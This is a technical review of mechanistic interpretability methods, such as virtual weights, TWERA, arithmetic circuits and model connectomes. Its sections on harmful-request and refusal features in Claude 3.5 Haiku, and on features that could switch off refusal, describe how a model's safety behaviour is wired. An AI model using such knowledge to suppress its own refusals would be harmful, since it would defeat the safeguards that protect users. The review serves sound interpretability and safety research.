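The "estimated" study shows how a guess about a feature can go wrong. On the first of three prompts, the researchers found connections to "estimate" and "total", but also to "spree", "havoc" and "frenzy". The second prompt suggested "with an estimated length", and the third a phrase ending in "estimated yearly revenue". Each new prompt seemed to support the same reading, which did fit many of the feature's strongest activations. Many of the weaker ones were quite different. The researchers had seen only the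 top of the feature's range, because all three prompts came from the six, out of 12,800, on which it fired most strongly. They noted afterwards that they should perhaps have taken the heavy involvement of attention as a warning.

The researchers also judged their own guesses, not entirely consistently. Their guesses about biology and legal text were both too narrow, but they counted the first as a failure and the second as mostly a success. Correctly predicting that a feature would be mostly uninterpretable is a success for the method, but it doesn't show that the feature's connections are readable. That leaves four clear successes, which is still impressive for guesses as specific as a semicolon in a citation.

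It is harder to say how much the weights contributed to these findings. The researchers used prompts to narrow thousands of possible upstream features down to the few that were active, then used global weights to work out what those features meant. They also had to decide which connections to ignore. In the interview study, the top connections included features for "gest", for "sector", and for "unlocks", "upstairs" and "downstairs". A person given only the weights would have found this much harder.

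Two follow-up tests compared the transcoders with the original model. The citation analysis had found no comma feature, although many of the strongest examples had a comma before the year. That result was correct, because removing the comma from "(Leisman, 1976;" lowered the feature's activation in the original model only slightly, from 12.5 to 12.1. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, both values fell to about 4.9.

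The mismatch was worse for the "caught" feature. In the original model, it activated at 19.97 on "He was caught" and only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With the transcoders in place, the values were 16.45 and 9.00, so the connections between transcoder features had largely lost a distinction that was clear in the original model.

### Harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a similar exercise in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model much larger than GPT-2 small and trained to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers started from a CLT feature that fires on harmful requests in general and traced its strongest global connections in both directions. Many of the incoming connections came from features for particular kinds of harm, such as hacking backdoors, and the outgoing ones led to features for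 refusing.

The features for particular harms fire mainly on ordinary documents like those used in pretraining, while the general harm features usually fire when a user asks the assistant for something harmful. The researchers suggest that the model learned about many separate harms in pretraining, and that later training connected them to a general feature that leads to refusal. They report that transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. That fits their explanation, but a transcoder trained on text with few refusals has little chance to learn refusal features, whichever stage of training produced them in the model.

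As a check, the researchers made attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the assistant refused, and these also had strong global connections to one another. The check is only partly independent, because attribution graphs use the same features and many of the same virtual weights.

The researchers ranked the connections by TWERA, which depends partly on how the two features fire together, rather than by raw virtual weight. Features about related subjects tend to fire together, so the ranking could look sensible even if the weights contributed little. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because different kinds of text activate the two groups, but it remains possible. *Circuit Insights* (2025) raises a related objection, that TWERA can differ greatly from the original weights and depends on the dataset used to calculate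 it.

This example was also one of the better ones. Ameisen and colleagues, from the same team, write that they mostly found global connections between features "rather difficult to understand", though they give harmful requests and arithmetic as examples of success. Even for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest raw weights had no clear link to games. They point to interference and to the influence through attention that these weights leave out.

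### Choosing examples and labelling features

The harmful-request feature alone would give too favourable an impression of global weights. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* says that it concentrates on cases where the methods worked, and that the researchers neither registered their hypotheses in advance nor made a blinded comparison. Results can differ greatly between features even within one small model. Turner and colleagues found that the largest weights of a Chinese-text feature made sense, while the list of largest weights for a feature for French word endings began with Arabic script.

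Broad labels also add flexibility, because features for weapons, fraud or hacking would all look like sensible inputs to a feature labelled "harmful request". Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made "numerous mistakes" when they labelled addition features from examples of text. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the error because they could test the feature on every relevant sum. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, and Ameisen and colleagues expect that telling apart dozens of slightly different refusal features is much harder.

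Researchers have mostly run controls on features rather than on connections. In the 2023 study, one author rated 162 features and neurons blind. The median score was 12 for the sampled ranges of feature activation and 0 for neurons. The score combined several criteria, including whether the logit weights fitted the explanation, so the result doesn't test the connections separately.

Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the result. The SAE found many features for single tokens, but its other features made little sense. However, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that, across a wide range of model sizes, SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers often got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained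 transformers. The two findings may be compatible, since a feature that fires on a single token is easy to explain and could score well without representing anything the model learned.

Some sensible connections could arise the same way. If a first-layer feature fires on one particular token, it will usually have a large virtual weight from that token's embedding, because that weight is the main reason it fires. This would also be true in an untrained network. A list of related tokens for a first-layer feature, like the Polish surnames in GPT-2 small, is therefore weaker evidence of learned structure than it looks. Connections between features in distant layers, like those in the citation study, are harder to explain this way.

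There seems to be no published control of this kind for global connections between features. Neither the blind case studies nor the work on harmful requests compared the real connections with shuffled ones or with those of a randomly initialised model. A simple control would keep the feature labels and firing statistics, shuffle the virtual weights, and have people rate the real and shuffled lists without knowing which is which. If the shuffled TWERA list for "harmful requests" also contained many specific harms, the firing statistics would explain most of the apparent structure.

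## Correcting connections by which features fire together

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues introduced TWERA, the score used to rank the harmful-request feature's connections. They developed it to deal with the "Say a game name" feature from their 18-layer model. Many of that feature's strongest raw connections seemed unrelated to games, but two fitted the label, one with another "Say a game name" feature and one with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

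One way to avoid connections that the model never uses is to study only the features active on a narrow task, such as addition. The other is to multiply each virtual weight by a number that reflects how the two features it connects fire together on real text.

### ERA and TWERA

Ameisen and colleagues tried two versions of this number. The simpler one gives the expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed for transcoders:

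$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all tokens in a dataset. The term $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The source adds $a_s V_{st}$ to the target's pre-activation, so ERA is the source's average contribution, counting tokens where the target is inactive as zero. It resembles an average over many attribution graphs, but leaves out attention.

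ERA depends heavily on how common the target is. If a target fires on one token in a thousand, and the source has an activation of 4 each time, the virtual weight is multiplied by only 0.004. Target-weighted ERA (TWERA) removes this effect:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. In the same example, it equals 4. Ameisen and colleagues use this weighting because features often respond to several unrelated things when they are only slightly active.

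For example, suppose a target fires on two tokens, with activation 1 on the first and 3 on the second. Source A has activation 2 on the first token and 0 on the second, and source B has the reverse. ERA multiplies both sources' virtual weights by the same number. TWERA multiplies A's by (2 × 1 + 0 × 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.5 and B's by (0 × 1 + 2 × 3) / (1 + 3) = 1.5. B's multiplier is larger because B is active on the token where the target is more active.

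The correction can completely change which connections look important. Here are three connections into one target:

| Raw virtual weight | How the features fire together | Factor | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never on the same token | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Source weakly active, on average, when the target fires | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Source strongly active when the target fires | 4 | 2 |

The largest raw weight drops to the bottom and the smallest rises to the top.

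When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more were interpretable. The other "Say a game name" feature and the ultimate frisbee feature stayed on the list, and many unrelated features disappeared. They conclude that the virtual weights contained useful signals that interference had hidden. However, this example covers only one feature, and they give no count of interpretable connections before and after.

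### Connections that are never used

Ameisen and colleagues surveyed 1,000 features of the same model to find out whether the game feature was unusual. They sampled evenly across layers from features that had appeared in attribution graphs for addition problems, and computed all of the sampled features' incoming and outgoing virtual weights. They then checked which pairs of features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data, and called the other pairs "unused". Turner and colleagues later described this as a survey of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Ameisen and colleagues report doing it on the 18-layer model.

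Most of the weights were small, and most of the small ones were unused. In many of the histogram's bins, fewer than 10% of the pairs had ever fired together. Features are so sparse that most pairs would be unused even in a model with no interference. In the largest CLT for this model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features are active on each token. A feature of average frequency would therefore fire about 1,300 times in 150 million tokens, and if features fired independently, only about one pair in a hundred would ever fire together.

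The large positive weights are better evidence. A positive weight pushes the target towards firing whenever the source fires, so a very large one should produce at least some coactivation. Yet a significant proportion of the connections were unused even beyond the 99.9999th percentile, roughly the largest one in a million. Ameisen and colleagues call this suggestive of interference but "not conclusive proof", since their sample may have missed the tokens on which those connections matter. The proportions might also differ for features unrelated to addition.

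Costa and Tolooshams found a pattern that may help explain the large unused weights. They studied SAEs trained on a 160-million-parameter model, with encoder and decoder vectors that had to match. The total overlap between features' directions grew during training, but the overlap weighted by how strongly features fire together rose at first and then fell. Training mainly separated the features that were active at the same time. These results concern overlap between features in one layer, not connections between layers, but a similar process would leave large weights between features that never fire together, because those weights don't raise the training loss.

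### How much of the meaning comes from the statistics

Ameisen and colleagues caution that many connections with extremely small virtual weights have high TWERA values, so their correction does much more than remove large interference weights. A weight of exactly zero would still give a TWERA of zero, but almost no weight is exactly zero, so nearly any connection can rank at the top if its two features fire together strongly enough.

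Coactivation alone can produce sensible-looking structure, which strengthens the doubt about the harmful-request list. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) linked SAE features that were active in the same passages of a biology textbook. Their graph recovered much of the book's division into chapters and subchapters, although no model weights went into its links. The chapter divisions had played some part in choosing the features, so the result isn't fully independent of them. They used a transcoder to build a separate graph for mechanisms, and drew a link only if activity on the chosen text supported it. With two graphs, a reader can tell whether two features merely occur together or one also feeds the other, whereas TWERA combines both kinds of information in one number.

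In the game example, both the weights and the coactivation statistics support the two features that were already near the top of the raw list. The features that appeared only after the correction are more doubtful. Interference may have hidden their real connections, or they may just fire on text about games. Ranking the same features by the coactivation factor alone would help distinguish these two possibilities.

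The signs of the connections offer another check. The factor is never negative, so the virtual weight alone determines whether a connection excites or suppresses its target. If the weights between related features were only noise, about half of the connections on a TWERA list would have the wrong sign, and some game features would strongly suppress "Say a game name". Ameisen and colleagues show the signs in their plots but do not run this check.

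Some small weights also rise for a good reason. A feature's activations have no natural unit. If a transcoder's decoder vectors for one feature were half as long and its activations twice as large, the feature would write the same thing to the residual stream, but its outgoing virtual weights would be half as large. The loss that Ameisen and colleagues use to train CLTs would not change, because activations enter it only through their product with the decoder vectors. Raw weights from two sources are therefore not strictly comparable. TWERA multiplies each weight by the source's activation, which cancels the difference. A tiny raw weight with a high TWERA may therefore be small only because its source feature has large activations.

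Turner and colleagues provide the best evidence that the corrected scores are informative about the model's behaviour. They treat ERA and TWERA as approximations to effectiveness, assuming that a large effect inside the model usually carries through to its output. They compared a version of ERA with Fisher effectiveness, a more direct estimate, across roughly 27,000 connections in their one-layer transformer and judged the two "quite similar".

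This reply is only partial. Both measures include the virtual weight and the source's activity, so they would agree to some extent whatever the model did. Turner and colleagues also modified ERA before the comparison, partly to improve how it handles suppression. And an effective connection can still be harmful. Some loss-based methods beat both scores in the kind of toy model that Olah and colleagues built, but they require too much computation for large models, as does Fisher effectiveness for most kinds of connection. Turner and colleagues therefore recommend more work on scores that need little computation, like ERA and TWERA.

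### Scores that change with the text

ERA and TWERA can change greatly with the dataset, even though the virtual weight stays the same. Suppose a target feature fires equally strongly on two kinds of text, and 99% of its activity in the dataset comes from the common kind. A source feature fires only on the rare kind, always with activation 4, and its virtual weight to the target is 2. Its TWERA is 0.01 × 4 × 2 = 0.08. In a dataset containing only the rare kind, the TWERA would be 8, a hundred times higher.

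So the correction loses some of the appeal of global weights, because a coactivation score provides little information about text unlike its dataset. If a feature triggers harmful behaviour only on a very unusual prompt, its connection will probably score near zero, just as an interference weight would.

Averaging also hides the difference between a connection that constantly contributes a little and one that contributes a lot but very rarely. In the example above, a source with the same virtual weight and a constant activation of 0.04 would also have a TWERA of 0.08. Costa and Tolooshams keep frequency and strength separate in their measure of interference. Researchers could do the same for connections and list the rare, strong ones separately.

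The method in *Circuit Insights* does not use a dataset. For each feature, it keeps only the connections from an earlier layer that are more than three standard deviations from the average. It collects the tokens associated with those upstream features, runs each token through the model, and discards any that do not activate the downstream feature.

The threshold is a weak filter by itself. If the virtual weights from a layer of 16,384 features were pure noise with a normal distribution, about 22 of them would be more than three standard deviations above the average. Most of the protection against interference therefore has to come from running the tokens through the model. That step suits features that respond to particular tokens in any context, and it confirms that a token activates the feature, but not that the connection that suggested the token is responsible.

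### Connections that switch features off

ERA and TWERA are least reliable for inhibition, where one feature suppresses another. Suppose a target feature receives 3 from its other inputs, and a source feature with activation 1 is connected to it by a weight of −1. The target's pre-activation is 2, so both features are active and the connection gets a negative score. If the weight is −6 instead, the pre-activation is −3 and the target is off. If this happens whenever the source fires, the two features are never active together, and both scores are zero even though the source suppresses the target completely.

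The same problem complicates the survey of unused connections. Large negative weights were especially likely to be unused, but Ameisen and colleagues note that this would be expected even without interference, because a strong negative weight can prevent the target from firing. Coactivation can't distinguish a negative connection that does nothing from one that fully suppresses its target. This gap matters for safety research, because a feature that switches off a refusal would be well worth finding.

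Turner and colleagues handle inhibition by calculating what the target's activation would have been without the connection. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the target's pre-activation and $f$ its activation, the contribution of a connection with virtual weight $V_{st}$ is

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - a_s V_{st})$$

where JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. In the example with a weight of −6, and with the threshold at zero, the target's activation is 0. Without the connection its pre-activation would be −3 + 6 = 3. The contribution is therefore −3 instead of 0.

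This calculation also corrects overestimates of excitation. If a target has a pre-activation of 1 and one source contributes 4 to it, ERA counts the full 4. But without that source, the pre-activation would be −3 and the target would be inactive, so the source raises the target's activation by only 1.

This calculation takes more compute, however, because researchers have to put each token's values through the nonlinear function separately, although they can skip tokens on which the source is inactive. For ERA and TWERA, they can collect one statistic for each pair of features and multiply it by the virtual weight at the end. The method can also still miss redundant inhibition. If two sources each contribute −6 to a target that otherwise receives 3, removing either one leaves the target at −3, which is still off, so each source gets a score of zero even though together they turn the target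 off.

### Connectomes of language models

Neuroscientists face a similar choice between measuring wiring and measuring activity. They map a brain's physical connections in a structural connectome, and they measure functional connectivity by recording which regions are active at the same time. Two 2026 projects apply these ideas to language models and, unlike TWERA, keep the two kinds of measurement separate.

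Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped SAE features with similar activity into "parcels", by analogy with regions of the cortex. They chose 270 parcels for Gemma 2 2B. They linked the parcels in a directed structural connectome, based on how feature directions in different layers align, and used it to interpret patterns of joint activity. For example, they report that certain pairs of parcels were more strongly coupled when the model refused a harmful request than when it complied.

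Their interventions show that the parcels affect the model's behavior. When they adjusted the activity of selected parcels, Gemma 2 2B's rate of refusing harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 38.3% to 98.6%. But intervening on a parcel changes everything it feeds into, so the result doesn't show that any particular link in the connectome is real. Directions can align because of interference between the many features that share the same space. With SAEs trained on the residual stream, they can also align because the stream carries the same information from one layer to the next, without the model computing anything new from it.

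Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, directly compared connections in the weights with activity, using attention heads instead of features. For each pair of heads in different layers, they multiplied the matrices through which the earlier head writes and the later head reads, and used the overall size of the product as the structural connection. They measured the functional connection by correlating the sizes of the two heads' outputs across a body of text, after removing the effect of the residual stream's size. If heads with strong structural connections also tend to be active together, the two measures should be correlated.

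Overall, the wiring between heads was barely correlated with their joint activity. The correlation was 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B, so wiring accounted for less than 1% of the variation in joint activity. In two smaller models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, it was −0.03 and 0.00. The correlation varied between layers, though. In Pythia-160M it was 0.40 in the early layers and slightly negative in the late ones, while in GPT-2 small it was 0.20 in both the middle and late layers. Heads are much coarser units than features, and this measure of wiring has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish connections that excite the later head from those that suppress it. The weak correlation therefore doesn't imply that connections between features would be equally uninformative.

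Li and colleagues had more success with activity alone. In GPT-2 small, earlier researchers had found 26 heads that help the model complete sentences with the right person's name, and sorted them into seven roles. Li and colleagues grouped the model's heads by their activity on general text and compared the groups with those roles. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the agreement was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 for a model of the same design with random weights. This shows that joint activity reflects something the model has learned, but it is not evidence for the structural connections, because the grouping did not use them.

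Agreement between connection weights and coactivation would be more informative for features, provided that researchers used raw virtual weights. Using TWERA would make the comparison circular, because TWERA already includes coactivation. If pairs with large positive raw weights fired together much more often than pairs with shuffled weights, the raw weights would clearly carry information about how the model behaves. Even then, a particular pair might fire together only because an earlier feature drives both, and the connection between them might contribute nothing. To rule that out, researchers have to change the source feature's activation and measure what happens to the target feature.

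## Tests on arithmetic and other tasks with known answers

People have to judge whether a list of strong connections makes sense, and quite different lists could pass. Arithmetic leaves less room for judgement because the correct connections can be written down before anyone looks at the weights. For example, a feature that fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 should excite a feature for answers ending in 5, but not one for answers ending in 2. There are 100 ordered pairs of final digits and ten possible final digits for the answer, which makes 1,000 possible connections. Only 100 of these are correct, so a random choice would be right one time in ten.

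A model can add in more than one way, so if the connections don't match the rules of addition, the model could be using another method. But a close match would be hard to explain by chance or generous interpretation.

### All 10,000 additions

Ameisen and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and their 18-layer model on prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", for every a and b from 0 to 99. Haiku's accuracy was 100%, and the 18-layer model's was 98.6%. They added "calc:" because the smaller model did much better with it.

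For each feature, they drew an operand plot, a 100 by 100 grid with one square for each problem. The shade of a square shows how active the feature is on the equals sign. Researchers usually label features from a sample of text, but this grid covers every problem, so it completely describes a feature's behaviour on the task.

The shapes in the plots suggested a few main types of feature. "Add" features depend on one of the two numbers, such as whether it ends in 9, and their plots have horizontal or vertical stripes. Lookup features fire when each number meets a condition, such as one ending in 6 and the other in 9, and their plots look like grids of dots. Sum features have plots with diagonal lines, because problems with the same answer lie on one diagonal. A perfect feature for sums ending in 5 would fire on 1,000 of the 10,000 problems, along 20 parallel diagonals. There were also features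 that fired on most of the problems, and others with irregular patterns, which had less influence on the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues then kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and looked at the virtual weights between them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, which form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with close to fifty trillion in the largest CLT for the same model. Unlike TWERA, this method does not change the weights, so firing statistics affect only which features are in the diagram.

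### From 36 + 59 to 95

Ameisen and colleagues follow one problem, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the patterns are clearer than in the 18-layer model. Features on the two numbers represent their final digits and rough sizes. Attention carries this information to the equals sign, where most of the calculation takes place. Direct virtual weights describe only the steps after this transfer.

The model works out the final digit and the approximate size of the answer in parallel:

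1. For the final digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 9 excites the lookup feature for 6 and 9. That feature excites one for sums ending in 5.
2. For the size, a feature for adding roughly 57 excites a lookup feature for "about 36 plus about 60". That feature excites one for sums near 92.
3. Both paths feed a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95. This fits, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

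Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

These steps come from an attribution graph, which describes a single run. The virtual weights also show connections that the model could use on other problems. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also excites features for sums ending in 15, 25 and 35, which presumably fire when the numbers are of a different size. The feature for sums ending in 5 also receives input from lookup features for 4 and 1 and for 8 and 7. The feature for adding a number ending in 9 excites lookup features for 9 and 1 and for 9 and 2. All of these connections are arithmetically correct, and most play no part in 36 + 59.

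This is some of the best evidence that raw virtual weights can be meaningful. The labels came from the features' activity and the connections from the weights, and the two agree as arithmetic predicts. Ameisen and colleagues report that most connections in the restricted diagram are interpretable in this way, but give no count. They could have scored the diagram against the table of 1,000 possible connections, which would also have shown how often a lookup feature excites the wrong digit.

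### Why the model needs lookup features

It might seem simpler for the features of the two numbers to excite a sum feature directly. Ameisen and colleagues show that this can't work in a single step. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of its inputs, so if each number makes its own contribution, the pre-activation has the form

$$f_{\text{pre}}(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c$$

Now take a feature that is meant to fire only when the answer is 5. It has to fire on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. But the formula implies that

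$$f_{\text{pre}}(1,4) + f_{\text{pre}}(2,3) = f_{\text{pre}}(1,3) + f_{\text{pre}}(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature fires when its pre-activation is above zero, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature therefore also fires on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, and both of those have the wrong answer. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

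A lookup feature can satisfy the constraint. For example, let $p(a)$ be 1 if the first number ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, let $q(b)$ be 1 if the second ends in 9 and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be −1.5. The pre-activation is 0.5 if both conditions hold, −0.5 if only one does, and −1.5 if neither does, so the feature fires only when both hold. A later feature can add up the outputs of several lookup features. Ten ordered pairs of final digits give an answer ending in 5, and a feature that receives input from the lookup features for all ten pairs will fire on every such sum.

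The constraint gives a reason, independent of anyone's labels, to expect an intermediate step. It applies to the model's own neurons as well as to transcoder features, since both put a sum of inputs through a nonlinear function. However, it doesn't require the intermediate step to be a table of digits. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. Lindsey and colleagues warn in their joint review that transcoders may break up such a structure into lookup features.

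### Suppressing parts of the calculation

Ameisen and colleagues tested their account of how the model computes 36 + 59 by setting groups of features to negative values while holding attention fixed. When they suppressed the final-digit feature on either number, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95 became less active, while the features for the size of the answer were mostly unaffected. When they instead suppressed the features for the numbers' rough sizes, the answer-size features became less active and the others were mostly unaffected.

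This separation supports the idea of two parallel paths, although part of it is unsurprising. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention fixed, such experiments are nearly certain to confirm a feature's effect on another that it feeds directly. The effects further along, including those on the final answer, are a better test of the idea.

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits the model gave after they suppressed a feature. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as it might if it had lost the 6 and added 9 to itself. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would give an answer ending in 2.

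Both wrong answers are in the nineties, as one would expect if the path for the size of the answer still worked and the path for the final digit did not. One could therefore predict roughly what kind of error the model would make from the diagram, but not which digit it would produce. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's prediction over a range of about five numbers, which also fits this account. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread it more widely.

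These interventions changed whole features on a single problem, so they tested the main route from 36 + 59 to 95 but not the many other connections in the diagram. Running them on all 10,000 problems would show whether 98 or 91 is more typical.

### Later years in GPT-2 small

Dunefsky and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind in 2024. They used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which should continue with a two-digit number greater than 37. Hanna and colleagues had already found that the MLP in the eleventh of the model's twelve layers is important for this task.

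The starting year comes earlier in the prompt, so its influence passes through attention. Dunefsky and colleagues allowed for this by including in their calculation the matrix that one attention head applies to the information it moves. The resulting connection strength is the same for every prompt, but its effect depends on how much attention the head gives to the year.

They ran all 100 prompts with a starting year from 1700 to 1799 and selected the transcoder features in the eleventh layer whose activations varied most. By weight, the strongest inputs to these features were first-layer features whose top tokens included two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance. However, the prompts differed only in the year, so any feature that varied between them must have depended on the year in some way.

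Comparing the features' inputs with their outputs gave a better test. For the three features that varied most, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each year would activate each feature, and how much the feature would raise or lower each year's score as an answer. A useful feature should promote years later than the ones that activate it and suppress earlier ones. All three roughly did this. The way they chose the features did not guarantee this result, since a feature could depend on the starting year and promote that same year.

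Dunefsky and colleagues also checked how many features the task needs. They kept the features that varied most, set the others in that layer to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to correct years than to incorrect ones. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and sets of fewer than 24 features did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which promoted all years about equally, made performance much worse. The researchers suggest that this equal promotion might explain the drop. This explanation seems incomplete, because an equal boost to every year doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another.

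Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that a more systematic analysis would strengthen their results. They studied three features on one narrow task, which can show that weights are sometimes informative but not how often they are.

### What a narrow task removes

Most of the connections that confuse a reader link unrelated features, so restricting the diagram to one task corrects for them. Keeping only the features active on addition removes nearly all of these connections.

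The restricted diagram also keeps inhibitory connections that TWERA would hide. If the lookup feature for 6 and 9 strongly suppresses a feature for sums ending in 2, the two never fire on the same problem. But each fires on some additions, so the diagram still shows both features and the negative weight between them.

However, researchers have to know in advance which features are relevant. The remaining features all relate to numbers, which makes it easier to find a plausible interpretation for any connection between them. The addition features also connect to millions of features outside the diagram, and those connections are as hard to interpret as before. The addition study therefore shows that researchers can interpret real connections when they know where to look, but not that they could have found them in the full diagram. This matters for safety because researchers can't choose suitable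 prompts for a harmful behaviour they don't suspect.

The cutoff of 10 prompts could also hide memorised answers. If a model had memorised the answer to 36 + 59, the feature responsible might fire only on that problem, or on that and 59 + 36, and the cutoff would remove it. A model that relied partly on memorised answers would therefore look more systematic than it was.

Arithmetic is also unusually orderly, because its concepts have exact definitions and 10,000 prompts cover every case. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that in ordinary language, broad labels such as "harmful request" lump together many features with more specialised roles. If so, a diagram could seem to make sense while missing most of the steps.

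### Shortcuts in vision models

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained CLTs on vision transformers, which treat patches of an image much as language models treat tokens. Instead of choosing a narrow task, they corrected each virtual weight by multiplying it by how often the two features are active together. This correction is simpler than TWERA because it ignores how strongly the features activate.

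They used the result to look for shortcuts, which are cues a model relies on even though they aren't part of the thing it is supposed to recognise. In a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they found that "graffiti" was linked to "freight car" and "bird feeder" to "hummingbird". Other researchers had already identified both shortcuts by a different method, so the links found in the weights match known relations.

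But Chen and colleagues present only these two examples, and their criterion is open to question. They count a feature as a shortcut if it has a large virtual weight to the target feature but is rarely active in images of the target class. Ameisen and colleagues treat a similar pattern in language models as a likely sign of interference. Both interpretations can be right, since a rare cue may have a large effect when it appears. Weights and coactivation statistics alone can't distinguish shortcuts from interference. It would help to know how many of the connections that meet the criterion are shortcuts, and whether pictures of graffiti without a train make the model more likely to answer "freight car".

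Their other test provides stronger evidence. For each of 50 randomly chosen classes, Chen and colleagues took the ten features with the strongest connections in that class's diagram and replaced their activations with average values. They repeated this with features ranked by raw weight or by coactivation alone, and with random features. The models were CLIP, which learned from images with captions, DINO, which learned from images without labels, and a model trained on ImageNet labels. Their accuracy was:

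| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | ImageNet-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random features | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by coactivation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by weight times coactivation | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined score found more important features than either of its parts in all three models. This suggests that the weights contain information that firing statistics don't. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for TWERA in language models. Small differences in the table may mean little, since replacing random features made CLIP more accurate. Because the experiment replaced whole features, it shows that the combined score identifies important features, but not that each connection works as the diagram indicates. Chen and colleagues say that their diagrams do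 not fully capture causal relations.

### Facts about the world

A natural next test for language models would use facts, such as which city is the capital of which country. Long lists of such facts exist, and they are closer than arithmetic to the ordinary knowledge that models learn from text. Nobody seems to have tested global connections against them at scale.

Ameisen and colleagues traced one fact in their 18-layer model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path led from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another led from the name to features for basketball. Suppressing the features for either the name or the word "sport" strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other path. They used an attribution graph for a single prompt, so the result doesn't directly show how the model stores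 facts in general.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer, using the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries to study Gemma 2 9B. It groups features by coactivation, then steers the model by changing each group's activations to see whether it gives the answer for a different country or a different kind of fact. But it doesn't check whether the weights connect each country to its capital.

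In their biology textbook study, Winnicki and colleagues included connections from a transcoder and measured what share of the connections' total strength was between features associated with the same chapter. This tests whether connections stay within a subject, a much looser standard than correctness. They treat their labels for individual connections as hints, not ground truth.

The same ten countries could provide a direct test. If a model has a feature for each country and one for each capital, there are 100 possible connections between countries and capitals. Each country's strongest connection should be to its own capital. By chance, this would happen for about one country in ten.

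Results for capital cities would be harder to interpret than those for addition. The word "France" should lead to "Paris" only when the text calls for a capital, so it isn't clear how large the correct weight should be. The features for France and Paris might also have similar directions just because the two words appear in similar text. Testing currencies too would help with this second problem. France, Germany and Spain use the euro, while Poland and the UK do not, so a general association between European words would not produce the right pattern.

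## Scoring every connection in a one-layer transformer

Restricting the diagram to one task leaves out nearly all of a model's connections. Turner and colleagues instead trained a language model small enough that they could estimate how much each of its virtual weights affects the output. For a random sample of the weights, they also measured whether each one improves or worsens the model's predictions. As far as they know, nobody had previously identified individual interference weights in a trained transformer by their effect on the loss.

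### Six families of connections

The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. It takes up to 1,024 tokens of English text or code as input. It has no normalization (the usual rescaling before each MLP), so every path through the stream is a fixed product of matrices.

Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, then multiplied out every path between the model's inputs, features and logits. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions, because the model adds a fixed vector for each position to the token's embedding. This gives six families of virtual weights:

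| Family | What one weight describes | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | How much the current token or position directly raises the score of an output token | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | How much the current token or position directly excites a feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | How much a feature raises the score of an output token | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through attention | How much a token or position raises an output token's score when a head attends to it | 83.9 million |
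| Input to feature through attention | How much a token or position excites a feature when a head attends to it | 83.9 million |
| Query to key | How strongly one token or position makes a head attend to another | 104.9 million |

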